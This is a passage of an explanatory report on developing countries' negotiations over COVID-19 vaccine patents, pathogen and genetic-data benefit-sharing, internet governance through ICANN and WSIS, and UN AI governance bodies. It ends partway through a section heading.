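The decision ministers adopted on 17 June 2022 kept only a small part of the proposal. For five years, a developing country may issue a compulsory licence for a COVID-19 vaccine and let the manufacturer export any share of the output to other developing countries. The decision therefore lifts the requirement that production be "predominantly" for the domestic market, without imposing most of the 2003 procedure. KEI's *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022), an analysis by a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, calls it a "narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction, not a waiver".

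According to the Congressional Research Service's *World Trade Organization* (2022), the 2022 decision encourages developing countries that can already make COVID-19 vaccines to give up the right to use it. These were the countries most able to benefit. In IPWatchdog's *WTO Announces COVID Vaccine Waiver Deal That Virtually No One Wants* (2022), James Love of KEI said that a new manufacturer might need two or three years to get a vaccine approved, which would use up about half of the decision's five-year term. Dunn and colleagues' count, which runs to the end of 2024, includes no licence under the decision, which expires in June 2027.

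The waiver covered only vaccines, and ministers gave themselves six months to decide whether to add tests and treatments. They were still deadlocked in January 2024, according to *TRIPS Waiver Decision for Equitable Access to Medical Countermeasures in the Pandemic* (2024), and no extension followed. Leaving out treatments mattered because generic companies know how to copy antiviral pills, whereas vaccines are much harder to copy. Pfizer and Merck had each licensed cheap versions of their pills for about a hundred countries, but a waiver could have helped the middle-income countries excluded from those licenses.

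### Permission and know-how

A chemist can analyse a pill and work out how to make its active ingredient. To win approval, a generic manufacturer usually has to show only that its version contains the same substance and that the body absorbs it in the same way. An mRNA vaccine, which consists of genetic instructions wrapped in tiny particles of fat, is harder to copy because its quality depends on how the factory mixes, filters and stores those particles. A patent need not include the factory's detailed procedures. Companies keep many of these secret, and their engineers learn others by experience. A regulator will also want new clinical evidence, because small changes in production can affect how a vaccine works.

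In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but it did not offer to teach other manufacturers how to make its vaccine. This created an unusual test of what permission alone can do. In 2021 the WHO set up an mRNA technology hub in Cape Town, where a small company, Afrigen, would work out how to make a vaccine like Moderna's and teach the method to manufacturers in other developing countries. Afrigen produced a first laboratory batch by early 2022, using published information and help from university scientists.

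The laboratory batch came quickly, but demand for COVID-19 vaccines collapsed before the hub could bring an approved vaccine to market, and the hub turned to using the method against other diseases. The developing countries gained some of the know-how without Moderna's cooperation, but too late for the pandemic. The test is imperfect because other companies also held relevant patents and Moderna's promise was temporary.

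Know-how was not always enough either. The South African company Aspen got a licence to make the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and sell it under its own brand. According to *Implementation of the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, its production lines stood idle because neither African governments nor the international purchasing schemes ordered any doses.

Africa still makes only 1 per cent of the vaccines it uses, against a target of 60 per cent by 2040, according to Wits University's *mRNA vaccine technology is key to Africa’s public health independence* (2026). Biovac, a Cape Town manufacturer that belongs to the mRNA programme, is building a plant that would raise its capacity to 500 million doses a year. The plant should be complete by 2028 and will make cholera vaccine first, followed by polio, pneumonia and meningitis vaccines, none of which use mRNA (Burger, *AfDB provides $15m to Biovac for new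 multi-vaccine production facility*, 2026). In November 2026 Biovac obtained a €75 million loan from the EU's investment bank, according to ABC News' *South Africa's Biovac aims to dramatically increase vaccine production* (2026).

### Why 2001 achieved more than 2022

The most important difference was that generic AIDS drugs already existed. Cipla made its offer nine months before Doha, so governments needed only legal security and money to buy them. In 2020 no independent company could make the mRNA vaccines, and even the full waiver would not have obliged Pfizer or Moderna to teach one how. The waiver might still have helped manufacturers of simpler vaccines, tests and drugs, particularly if members had agreed to it early.

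Governments agreed to the Doha Declaration in 2001 partly because its demands were narrow. Apart from the exemption for the poorest countries, it mainly confirmed rights that rich countries had already conceded, whereas the COVID-19 proposal would have suspended rules they wanted to keep. A narrow agreement may still be of little use, however. The 2022 decision was also narrow, and generic companies had no vaccine ready to sell under it.

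Public shaming made the lawsuit against South Africa too embarrassing to continue, and it probably contributed to the American change of position in 2021. It was less effective in the vaccine campaign because the opponents could offer donated doses instead, and their own voters were also waiting for vaccines. The developing countries also lacked the leverage they had in Doha, where rich countries needed their consent to start a trade round. By June 2022, vaccine supplies had grown and the opponents had little to lose by waiting.

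### What patents pay for

The drug companies had a serious argument about incentives. It costs far more to develop a medicine than to copy it, and a company that expected immediate copies would have little reason to pay for large trials. Companies had invested in the drugs Cipla copied partly because they expected to profit in rich countries. *TRIPS to Where?*, a review of licensing research, reports that opponents of the COVID-19 waiver said it would discourage inventors and make companies less willing to share technology. This was a particular concern with mRNA, because a company that revealed its methods for one vaccine might lose its advantage in others. Balfour reported that the industry's international federation responded to the 2022 decision by arguing that trade barriers were a bigger obstacle to vaccine access than patents.

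The argument is much weaker for AIDS drugs in Africa. Companies sold very little there at $10,000 a year, so they lost few sales to generics as long as the cheap pills stayed out of Europe and America. The argument is also weaker for COVID-19 vaccines, because governments carried much of the financial risk through research grants and advance orders. Correa (2018), in *Flexibilities provided by the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights*, goes further, noting that the number of new medicines approved each year fell after TRIPS took effect. That is weak evidence against patents, because drugs approved in the late 1990s came from research that began well before the agreement.

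Companies increasingly prefer voluntary licences, which let generic makers supply poorer countries while the patent holder keeps rich markets for itself. Since 2010 the Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed body, has negotiated more than 30 such licences. Under a licence from the American company Gilead, the Indian company Dr. Reddy's has agreed to sell lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection, for $40 a year, according to the British campaign network STOPAIDS.

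These licences can also include technical help, which a compulsory licence cannot force a company to give. But the patent holder chooses which countries a licence covers, and middle-income countries often pay more. UNAIDS's *Evidence reveals cross-country price variation for the procurement of HIV treatment* (2026) finds that prices for second-line HIV drugs, which patients need when the usual ones stop working, rise significantly with a country's income. Gilead's 2024 licences for lenacapavir covered 120 countries but left out Brazil, where the company had run part of the drug's trials.

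## Virus samples and genetic data

In 2006 Indonesia was supplying bird flu viruses to the world's laboratories and expected to get little of the resulting vaccine, a problem similar to Brazil's with lenacapavir. But vaccine makers needed more samples, and Indonesia could withhold them. The dispute led to an agreement under which companies that receive flu viruses owe money and vaccines in return. Developing countries have since tried to extend this arrangement to other diseases and to genetic data, but data is much harder to charge for because companies can usually download it without asking anyone.

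### Indonesia stops sending samples

Flu viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. Since 1952, national laboratories have sent samples to a network coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). The network's reference centres, most of them in rich countries, chose suitable viruses and gave them to companies free of charge, with no conditions on who would get the vaccine.

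By the end of 2007, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than 90 people in Indonesia, more than in any other country. In 2006 the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that the Australian company CSL had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. Nobody had asked Indonesia's permission, although under the WHO's 2005 guidance laboratories were supposed to get the originating country's permission before passing a virus outside the WHO's network. The world's factories could make only a few hundred million doses of flu vaccine a year, and rich countries had already begun to reserve them. Around the end of 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples. In February 2007 it made a preliminary agreement to supply them to the American company Baxter in return for help making vaccines.

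Supari claimed that a virus found in Indonesia belonged to Indonesia. She could point to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) of 1992, which recognises each state's sovereign rights over its genetic resources. Many lawyers doubted that a treaty for conserving species covered a virus that people wanted to eliminate. But no treaty obliged Indonesia to hand over samples, so its leverage did not depend on winning the legal argument.

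In May 2007 the WHO's members agreed to negotiate new rules, and Indonesia sent a few more samples. The 2009 swine flu pandemic strengthened Indonesia's case. Rich countries had ordered most of the vaccine in advance, and the WHO could not start delivering donated doses to poorer countries until January 2010, after the pandemic had peaked in most places.

### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Under the framework, countries are to keep sending flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and companies that use the network have two obligations in return.

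Together, the companies pay half of the network's running costs, a contribution of $28 million a year when payments began in 2012. The WHO spends most of this on laboratories, surveillance and other preparations in developing countries. Each vaccine maker that receives viruses also signs a contract with the WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list of six. These include donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, reserving at least 10 per cent for the WHO at an affordable price, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

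The contracts bind the companies that sign them, even though the framework is not a treaty. Because companies sign before a pandemic starts, the WHO does not have to bargain for doses while richer buyers are competing for them. But 10 or 20 per cent of production is a small share for countries with most of the world's people, and a government could still stop a factory in its territory from exporting. No flu pandemic has yet tested the contracts. The framework also covers only influenza, and its obligations apply to physical samples, not to the genetic sequences that laboratories read from them.

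### Why a sample is no longer necessary

The CBD set up a similar exchange for plants, animals and microbes, and its members set out the details in the Nagoya Protocol of 2010. Suppose a French cosmetics company wants to develop a cream from a plant that grows in Madagascar. It needs permission from the authorities there and a contract stating what it will give in return, such as a royalty. France must then check that the company has complied, since Madagascar can't enforce its rules in France.

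These rules apply when somebody collects a specimen. But scientists routinely publish the genetic sequences of what they collect, and the main public databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, let anyone download them anonymously. A company can find a useful gene in a database, order a synthetic copy and insert it into yeast without needing a permit from the country where the organism lives. Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) says drug, biotechnology and cosmetics firms have "plumbed" these databases for free.

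Vaccine developers no longer always need a sample of a virus to design a vaccine. In August 2006 Indonesia agreed to publish the genetic sequences of its bird flu viruses, but it still had leverage a few months later because manufacturers needed the virus itself. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the sequence of the new coronavirus, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later without a sample.

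In December 2022 the CBD's members agreed that companies using genetic sequence data should pay into a common fund, whichever country the data came from. They had two reasons not to extend the Nagoya system to sequences, with a contract for each one. A researcher may compare thousands of sequences from dozens of countries, and it would often be impossible to tell which of them had led to a product. Scientists in developing countries also use the free databases.

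### The Cali Fund

The members worked out the details in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024, and the fund opened in February 2025. IDDRI, a French think tank, notes that many developing countries had long called for such a fund. It covers "digital sequence information", the negotiators' term for genetic data. Large companies in industries that use such data should pay 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue each year. These industries include pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, and AI services that work with genetic data. A drug company with revenue of $10 billion and profits of $2 billion would owe $20 million based on profits or $10 million based on revenue. At least half of the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

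Payment into the fund is voluntary. A preparatory document had mentioned $1 billion a year, but by October 2026 the fund had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The British firms Prozomix and TierraViva AI had paid $5,000 and $1,000, the Belgian firm E-BIOM had paid $1,085, and two others had promised a further $3,571.

Juliette Landry of IDDRI told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Pakhi Das, of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet, said that no country has passed or is even discussing a law to encourage contributions. Companies also fear paying twice, with some reason, because the fund does not replace national rules. Since 2015, for example, Brazil has charged up to 1 per cent of net revenue on products developed from its genetic resources, including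 genetic information. The drug industry's international federation says the fund "relies on inaccurate assumptions" about how companies use the data to discover medicines.

A charge on total revenue is simple because nobody has to trace which sequence went into which product, but it is crude because a company pays the same whether it depends on genetic data or hardly uses it. Ministers discussed this at the CBD's conference in Yerevan in October 2026. In a letter titled *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the Armenian COP17 President asked them whether companies should be able to count only revenue from products that use such data. That would be fairer to some firms but would make tracing necessary again.

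The president's draft decision, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the two rates, left payment voluntary and called for a study of charges on particular products. It also supported temporary certificates to give paying companies some legal protection. The fund could make early payments only if it reached $150 million, more than 20,000 times what it had collected. The draft referred the harder questions to a working group, which is to report to the next conference in 2028. Countries approved all the major texts at the end of the conference, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

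### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

After COVID-19, developing countries wanted the influenza exchange to cover any disease that might cause a pandemic. The WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, without the United States, which left the organisation in January 2026. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers are to make about 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produce them. They would donate at least half of that share. But the agreement leaves the terms of the exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the WHO's members have adopted the annex.

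Countries negotiating the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 they extended it by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), written for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, compares the two proposals under discussion in July. Under the Africa Group's plan, countries would keep control of their samples and raw data, and users would apply for access through a network of national and regional institutions. The European Union, home to several large manufacturers, would instead link existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different levels of access.

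The two sides also disagree about contracts. In December 2025, more than 80 countries, mostly from the Africa Group and the 33-member Group for Equity, submitted draft standard contracts that would impose enforceable obligations on anyone receiving a pathogen from the start. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that the EU opposes such contracts and that its chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, replied that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to". According to Buder, however, the EU's plan also includes binding contracts. The dispute is partly about when the terms are set. The EU would accept minimum requirements in the annex and let the WHO negotiate with each manufacturer later, while the developing countries want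 the terms settled before they promise to share anything.

Countries also disagree about outbreaks that fall short of a pandemic. Some rich countries wanted access to the germs behind such outbreaks without promising vaccines or drugs in return, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. One delegate said developing countries could not accept a duty to share on those terms.

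After two weeks of negotiations in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Governments now aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

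### Does withholding samples endanger everyone?

Critics of Indonesia said it was risking other people's lives. Scientists watch new samples for signs that a virus is becoming resistant to drugs or spreading more easily between people, and a delay of a few weeks could lead to many deaths. H5N1 did not become a pandemic while Indonesia was withholding samples, but nobody could have known that in advance. Indonesians were also among those most at risk.

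The usual reply is that sharing without any return is dangerous too. A disease keeps spreading and mutating where people have no vaccine, and a government that expects only harm from reporting an outbreak has less reason to look for one. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa and Botswana quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and dozens of countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa. The episode helps explain why governments want the terms of sharing in writing, though it does not prove that unfair treatment stops countries from sharing, since the scientists had already shared their data.

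The objection is convincing when a government withholds samples during an outbreak, but weaker when companies sign contracts beforehand, because samples can then move as soon as an outbreak begins. The influenza framework uses such contracts, and the flu network has continued to operate under it. But the draft contracts for the new annex would cover far more users, including academic laboratories and small firms that may never sell a product. The EU and other industrial countries argue that this could slow research and encourage users to avoid the system.

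Some of the developing countries' allies share this concern. James Love, whose organisation KEI supported the COVID-19 patent waiver, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that tying information to benefits would hinder scientific collaboration. He also doubts that it would give suppliers much leverage, because several countries usually have the same pathogen and a company can get it from whichever asks for the least. He would impose the obligations when a manufacturer seeks approval to sell its product, regardless of which samples or data it had used.

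### Claims on data that others have copied

Love's proposal would address the main weakness of claims on published data. Indonesia could bargain over a virus while it still held the samples, but a country cannot take back a genetic sequence once people have downloaded it. It then has to rely on companies to pay voluntarily, which has raised $7,085 for the Cali Fund, or on a government that can make them pay. A regulator can refuse to approve a vaccine without having to prove where the underlying data came from.

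Such a rule would work best in the United States and Europe, where manufacturers earn much of their money, but those governments would have to agree to it, and the United States has not joined the CBD either. India or Brazil could apply the rule in their own markets, but a government that refused to approve a vaccine in a pandemic would hurt its own citizens first. A levy on ordinary medicines or cosmetics would be less risky, although companies might pass the cost on to buyers.

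AI makes it even harder to trace who supplied the data, because models are trained on huge numbers of genetic sequences at once. *'Where applicable'* (González Senosiain, 2026) describes data used by AI as part of the dispute in Yerevan over who should pay for genetic data. Tracing who supplied the text and speech that AI companies have already collected is similarly difficult.

A country has more leverage when the data it shares goes out of date. Flu viruses keep changing, so a company that has last year's virus will still need the network for next year's, which gives it a reason to keep to its contract. The genetic sequence of a medicinal plant stays useful for decades, and a company that has copied it may never need to go back to the country the plant came from.

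## Who runs the internet

The internet's central directory is public, but unlike a public genetic database, which a company can copy and use alone, it is useful only if everyone relies on the same version. Until 2016, the US government had to approve every change to it. Developing countries spent more than a decade trying to move that power to an international body, but the United States eventually gave it to a private organisation in California, where governments mainly give advice.

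### One list for the whole network

Computers on the internet find one another by number, and the domain name system translates names into those numbers. Suppose someone in Nairobi opens a website whose address ends in .br, Brazil's domain. The internet provider's computer gets the location of the .br directory from a root server, then uses that directory and any below it to find the site's number. Every root server uses the same list, the root zone file, which gives the location of each top-level domain, such as .br or .com. If someone deleted .br from the list, addresses ending in .br would gradually stop working around the world.

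The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, manages the internet's list of top-level domains. It also decides which new ones to add and sets policy for distributing blocks of numerical addresses. Until 2016 it did this under agreements with the US Department of Commerce. ICANN does not control what people publish, and most of the internet has no central manager, as Mayer-Schönberger and Ziewitz (2007) explain in *Jefferson Rebuffed*.

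Washington is not known to have deleted a country's domain in a political dispute. When the American administrator in Iraq asked ICANN to assign .iq to the incoming Iraqi government, ICANN refused, saying the country was not yet stable enough. But in August 2005, after a formal protest from the US government, ICANN postponed its decision on .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography. It rejected the domain the next year and approved it only in 2011. Only the United States could refuse to add a new domain to the list of top-level domains, though other governments could object.

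### What each side wanted in Geneva and Tunis

The dispute came to a head at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference that met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Before the Geneva meeting, The Washington Times (2003) reported that China, Brazil, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia were leading an effort to put the internet under the control of the UN or its member governments. Yoshio Utsumi, head of the ITU, said that Brazil strongly favoured putting his agency in charge, and that South Africa and Senegal also favoured a UN role. The American delegation insisted that the private sector should stay in charge. Governments postponed the decision by asking the UN to study the question.

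The resulting Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) had 40 members from governments, companies and civil society. They agreed that "no single Government should have a pre-eminent role" but disagreed about what should replace the American government's. Three of their four models put a council of governments in charge of policy, with companies and civil society as advisers or observers. The other gave ICANN no new overseer, though its advisory committee of governments might need a larger role.

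The United States government had already declared that it would "maintain its historic role" in authorising changes to the root. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, set out this position in *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* in June 2005.

*Brazil's statement* (Afonso, 2005) reproduces the speech with which Brazil opened the next round of talks in September. "In our digital world, only one nation decides on behalf of us all," its delegate complained. Brazil supported the three models that included a council of governments. It also wanted a global forum that could make decisions, arguing that one that could only talk would be "nothing but a kindergarten".

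Other developing countries wanted less. India opposed a "root and branch" change, according to the WSIS Executive Secretariat's *Compilation of comments received on the Chair's Paper (DT/10), Chapter Three* (2005). Argentina, supported by Mexico and Singapore among others, proposed improving the existing institutions. African governments asked for cheaper connections, affordable hardware and software, regional management of root servers and national control of country domains. African internet providers had to pay the full cost of the cable link to Europe or America, even though traffic ran both ways. Rwanda listed these costs among its main concerns in the WSIS Executive Secretariat's *Compilation of comments received on the report of the Working Group* (2005). It added that a country more or less had to help develop the internet before it could participate fully in governing it.

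On 30 September the European Union, which had kept a low profile, proposed that a new international body set policy and leave daily operations to ICANN. Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran and Saudi Arabia promptly supported the proposal, according to *WSIS PrepCom III Meets in Geneva; Leaves Key Issues Unresolved* (2005), an American diplomatic cable published by Scoop. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, then wrote to her British counterpart, whose country held the EU presidency, objecting to "burdensome intergovernmental oversight". JURIST's *Rice letter instrumental in keeping US control over internet* (2005) suggests that her letter may have changed the outcome.

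The September talks also gave the United States some support for its warnings about government control. The summit's secretariat had refused to admit Human Rights in China, a US-based group, because it would not identify its anonymous donors. When the United States asked delegates to reconsider, China moved not to discuss the matter and won by 52 votes to 35, with 35 abstentions. Cuba tried to revive the new world information and communication order. Several Western governments said they were worried about freedom of expression in Tunisia, the host of the next meeting.

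### The compromise

The Tunis deal left ICANN and the American contract unchanged. In the text published by the ITU, governments asked the UN to convene an Internet Governance Forum, open to companies, experts and civil society as well as governments. The forum would have "no oversight function" and could not bind anyone. Governments were also to develop "enhanced cooperation" so they could handle international internet policy, though not daily technical operations, "on an equal footing". The text named no institution to do this and no remedy for a government denied an equal part. It stated that countries should stay out of decisions about one another's domains, which addressed the fear that a country's domain could be deleted but created no legal obligation.

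Mayer-Schönberger and Ziewitz write that developing countries accepted the compromise because they cared more about getting connected than about overseeing ICANN. This fits what the African governments had asked for. The United States also had little reason to offer more, because the existing system worked and a rival root would have cut its users off from part of the network. The European Commission (2006) nevertheless called the outcome a success for the EU.

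In 2009 China opposed renewing the Internet Governance Forum, arguing that many developing countries lacked the resources to take part (CircleID's *China Calls for End to Internet Governance Forum* (2009)). It wanted talks between governments instead, but the UN renewed the Forum anyway. In 2011 India told the General Assembly that nobody had done anything substantial about enhanced cooperation (Singh's *India's proposal for a United Nations Committee for Internet-Related Policies (CIRP)* (2011)). It proposed a committee of 50 governments that would meet for two weeks a year, oversee the internet's technical bodies and draw part of its money from domain registration fees. Singh denied that this was an attempt to take over the internet, but Indian companies and internet activists were not reassured, and the government dropped the proposal.

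### The Digital Solidarity Fund

The summit also produced a fund to help poor countries get online. Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, proposed it in 2003, when the ITU estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of people in low-income countries subscribed to the internet. The United States and other industrial countries replied that existing aid was enough and that private companies would build the networks if governments created the right conditions. The resulting Digital Solidarity Fund opened in Geneva in March 2005. The World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) welcomed it as a mechanism "of a voluntary nature".

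The Fund's main idea was a 1 per cent levy on public contracts for computers and telecommunications. A city that bought €1 million of computers would require the winning supplier to pay €10,000 to the Fund. The supplier could recover the money by bidding higher, so the city's taxpayers might bear the cost. No government had to impose the levy, and only a few governments and cities took part. The Fund raised a few million euros and closed before the end of the decade. Like the Cali Fund for genetic data, it was weak because those who declined to pay lost nothing.

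Private mobile phone companies connected far more people than the Fund could have, which supports part of the rich countries' argument. But 2.2 billion people are still offline (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*), and many of them live where a network would lose money.

### The Dubai treaty

Governments next clashed in Dubai in December 2012, over a 1988 ITU treaty on how telephone companies exchange international traffic. Russia, China and several Arab states had drafted proposals to extend the treaty to internet names and addresses. They withdrew these during the conference, but many people in Washington still saw the meeting as a UN attempt to take over the internet.

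The final text was milder. It stated that the treaty did not cover the content of telecommunications, but it included articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, which the United States and its allies feared governments would use to justify filtering. An attached non-binding resolution also encouraged the ITU to work on internet matters. African states then asked for a line in the preamble recognising every country's right of access to international telecommunication services. Cuba and Sudan, both under American sanctions, had reason to want this. Iran called for a vote, and the line passed by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The United States announced that it would not sign the treaty.

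Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did and 55 did not.

| Decision in Dubai | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 89 | Brazil, China, Egypt, Indonesia, Nigeria, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, South Africa |
| Did not sign | 55 | United States, Japan, all EU members, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, India, Kenya, Peru, Philippines |

Developing countries split mainly because they had different interests in telecommunications. Many signers had a state-owned or dominant telephone company that was losing income from international calls as people switched to internet services. The treaty also offered them clearer mobile roaming prices and a resolution on connecting landlocked countries to fibre-optic cables. India earned large sums by exporting software and computer services, and Kenya had a growing internet industry. Both also had active domestic groups that opposed a larger role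 for the ITU. Some delegations that did not sign said they needed to consult their capitals first. Close relations with Washington probably influenced several of the Latin American refusals.

The split had few practical consequences. The new treaty took effect in 2015 among the countries that accepted it, and the 1988 version continued to apply to the others.

### Surveillance and the end of the American contract

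In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), began disclosing how widely the agency collected internet data. A speaker in Carnegie Council's *The Global War for Internet Governance* contrasts these revelations with an earlier speech in which Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, urged American companies to resist repressive governments' requests for surveillance. In September Brazilians learned that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff and the state oil company, Petrobras. Rousseff cancelled a state visit to Washington and condemned the surveillance at the UN General Assembly.

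The NSA had obtained its data from American companies and from cables, without needing the root zone file. But the disclosures made it much harder to argue that the United States was a neutral guardian of the internet. In October the heads of ICANN and other technical bodies called for faster progress towards ending the special American role. ICANN's chief executive then went to see Rousseff, who agreed to host a conference.

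About 1,500 people from 97 countries attended the NETmundial conference in São Paulo in April 2014. Ministers queued to speak like everyone else, with separate queues for governments, companies, civil society, and technical and academic experts. The meeting adopted a non-binding statement that mildly criticised mass surveillance and endorsed multistakeholder governance, meaning decision-making shared by those four groups. Russia and Cuba objected to the text, and India did not endorse it. Brazil had wanted a council of governments in 2005, but it was now sponsoring multistakeholder governance, the main alternative.

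By then the United States had agreed to let the contract expire. It had planned to do so since 1998 but kept postponing it. In March 2014 the Commerce Department asked ICANN to design a replacement, on condition that no government or intergovernmental organisation took over the American role. Republican critics, led by Senator Ted Cruz, said the change would hand the internet to authoritarian governments, and four states sued to stop it. A judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

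Under the new arrangement, five groups acting together can reject ICANN's budget or dismiss its directors. They represent address registries, managers of country domains, ordinary users, governments, and the companies and others concerned with domains such as .com. Governments are only one of the five, and they cannot take part when the other groups challenge a decision that ICANN based on governments' advice. Developing countries therefore got rid of the formal American veto but did not gain the authority they had sought. ICANN also remains subject to American courts and sanctions law, which Brazil and others continued to complain about.

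### The twenty-year review

The United Nations reviewed the summit's results in 2025. India had announced in 2015 that it was reversing the position behind its 2011 proposal, and its government said in comments on the draft that multistakeholder governance "must remain the default approach". Other governments wanted more emphasis on state sovereignty. According to Afnic, which manages France's domain, delegates were still contesting a compromise text days before the deadline, and the president of the General Assembly had to step in. The Assembly adopted the final text by consensus on 17 December 2025.

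The new resolution makes the Internet Governance Forum permanent, ending the need for periodic renewal, as Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* notes. The Forum still cannot make binding decisions, and the UN's dialogue on AI has a similar design. Enhanced cooperation still has no institution of its own, according to BTW Media's *Enhanced cooperation a phrase searching for an institution*. ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* describes a task force that will study financing and report in 2027. African governments nevertheless welcomed the outcome, according to Kamau's *U.N. General Assembly Adopts WSIS+20; ICANN Highlights the Role of Collaboration*. The next review is due in 2035.

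### Governments or stakeholders?

Supporters of government control argue that a multistakeholder body represents whoever can afford to attend. ICANN holds three meetings a year in different parts of the world, and much of its work is done through long technical documents in English. A large American company can assign lawyers to this full-time, but a small firm in Malawi cannot. The 2005 working group listed cost and distance among the barriers to participation. Even a poor government can at least claim to act for people who will never attend a meeting.

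The dispute over .amazon supports this complaint. The retailer Amazon applied for the domain in 2012, and Brazil, Peru and other countries of the Amazon basin objected to a company owning the name of their region. ICANN's advisory committee of governments recommended rejecting the application, and ICANN did so. The company appealed, and in 2017 an independent panel found that ICANN should have judged the governments' public-interest reasons for itself. ICANN approved the application in 2019, after attempts at a compromise failed.

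The opposing argument is that government control mainly serves governments. *The Rising Geopolitics* (2016) observes that China and others who favour it also want more control over the flow of information. Only states vote at the ITU, and many of the ministries concerned also own a telephone company. In 2012 Saudi Arabia objected to more than 150 proposed domains, including .gay. ICANN eventually approved .gay, but a council of governments might well have blocked it. This risk is easy to exaggerate, however, because a government can already block websites at home without controlling the root.

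ICANN has passed one important test since the American contract ended. In late February 2022, days after Russia invaded, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke .ru and Russia's other domains. ICANN refused, saying that its job was to keep the internet working, not to punish anyone. Developing countries had worried in 2005 that a country could lose its domain in a political dispute, and here a private body protected one even though many Western governments would have sympathised with the request. The refusal is good evidence that ICANN can run the list of domains impartially. It is weaker evidence for multistakeholder control of matters such as connection costs or the use of personal data, where companies would have to give up money.

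## Developing countries and AI at the United Nations

The UN has moved faster on AI than it did on internet policy. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in March 2024, and by the end of August 2025 it had agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The G77 supported both, but neither can make rules for companies or countries. A fund to help poorer countries develop AI was still only a proposal when leaders met in New York in September 2026.

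### Two resolutions, a compact and a panel

The United States and China each led one of the General Assembly's first two resolutions on AI, and each co-sponsored the other's. The American resolution focused on safe and trustworthy systems and called on governments not to use AI that cannot comply with human rights law. The Chinese resolution focused on capacity-building, which means helping countries get the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to build, use and regulate AI. It also called for a non-discriminatory business environment, which suited China because its companies could not buy the best American chips. Developing countries had no reason to choose between the two resolutions. More than 120 governments co-sponsored the American one and more than 140 co-sponsored the Chinese one.

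In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology. They promised a panel and a dialogue on AI, and asked the secretary-general to find ways to pay for capacity-building. Governments took another eleven months to settle the details.

| Date | Decision of the General Assembly | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | None |
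| 1 July 2024 | Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity-building | None |
| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | None |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating the panel and the Dialogue | None |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |

Under resolution 79/325, the panel's experts review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and publish a report each year. The resolution gives them no right to see a company's unpublished work. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside other UN conferences, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. Its subjects include safety, human rights and open-source software.

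The G77 joined the consensus with some reluctance. Iraq, speaking for the group, told the Assembly that nobody should mistake its "considerable flexibility" for a compromise on capacity-building or participation, according to the UN's record of the meeting. The European Union sounded more satisfied. It got the two things it had wanted, an independent panel and a Dialogue open to companies, researchers and civil society. In January 2026 the G77 was still asking for a "strong intergovernmental foundation", so that states' priorities would be central to the results. This was a milder version of the argument over ICANN. The developing countries accepted that non-governmental groups would take part, but they did not want governments to have only the same standing as other participants.

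### The vote on the panel's members

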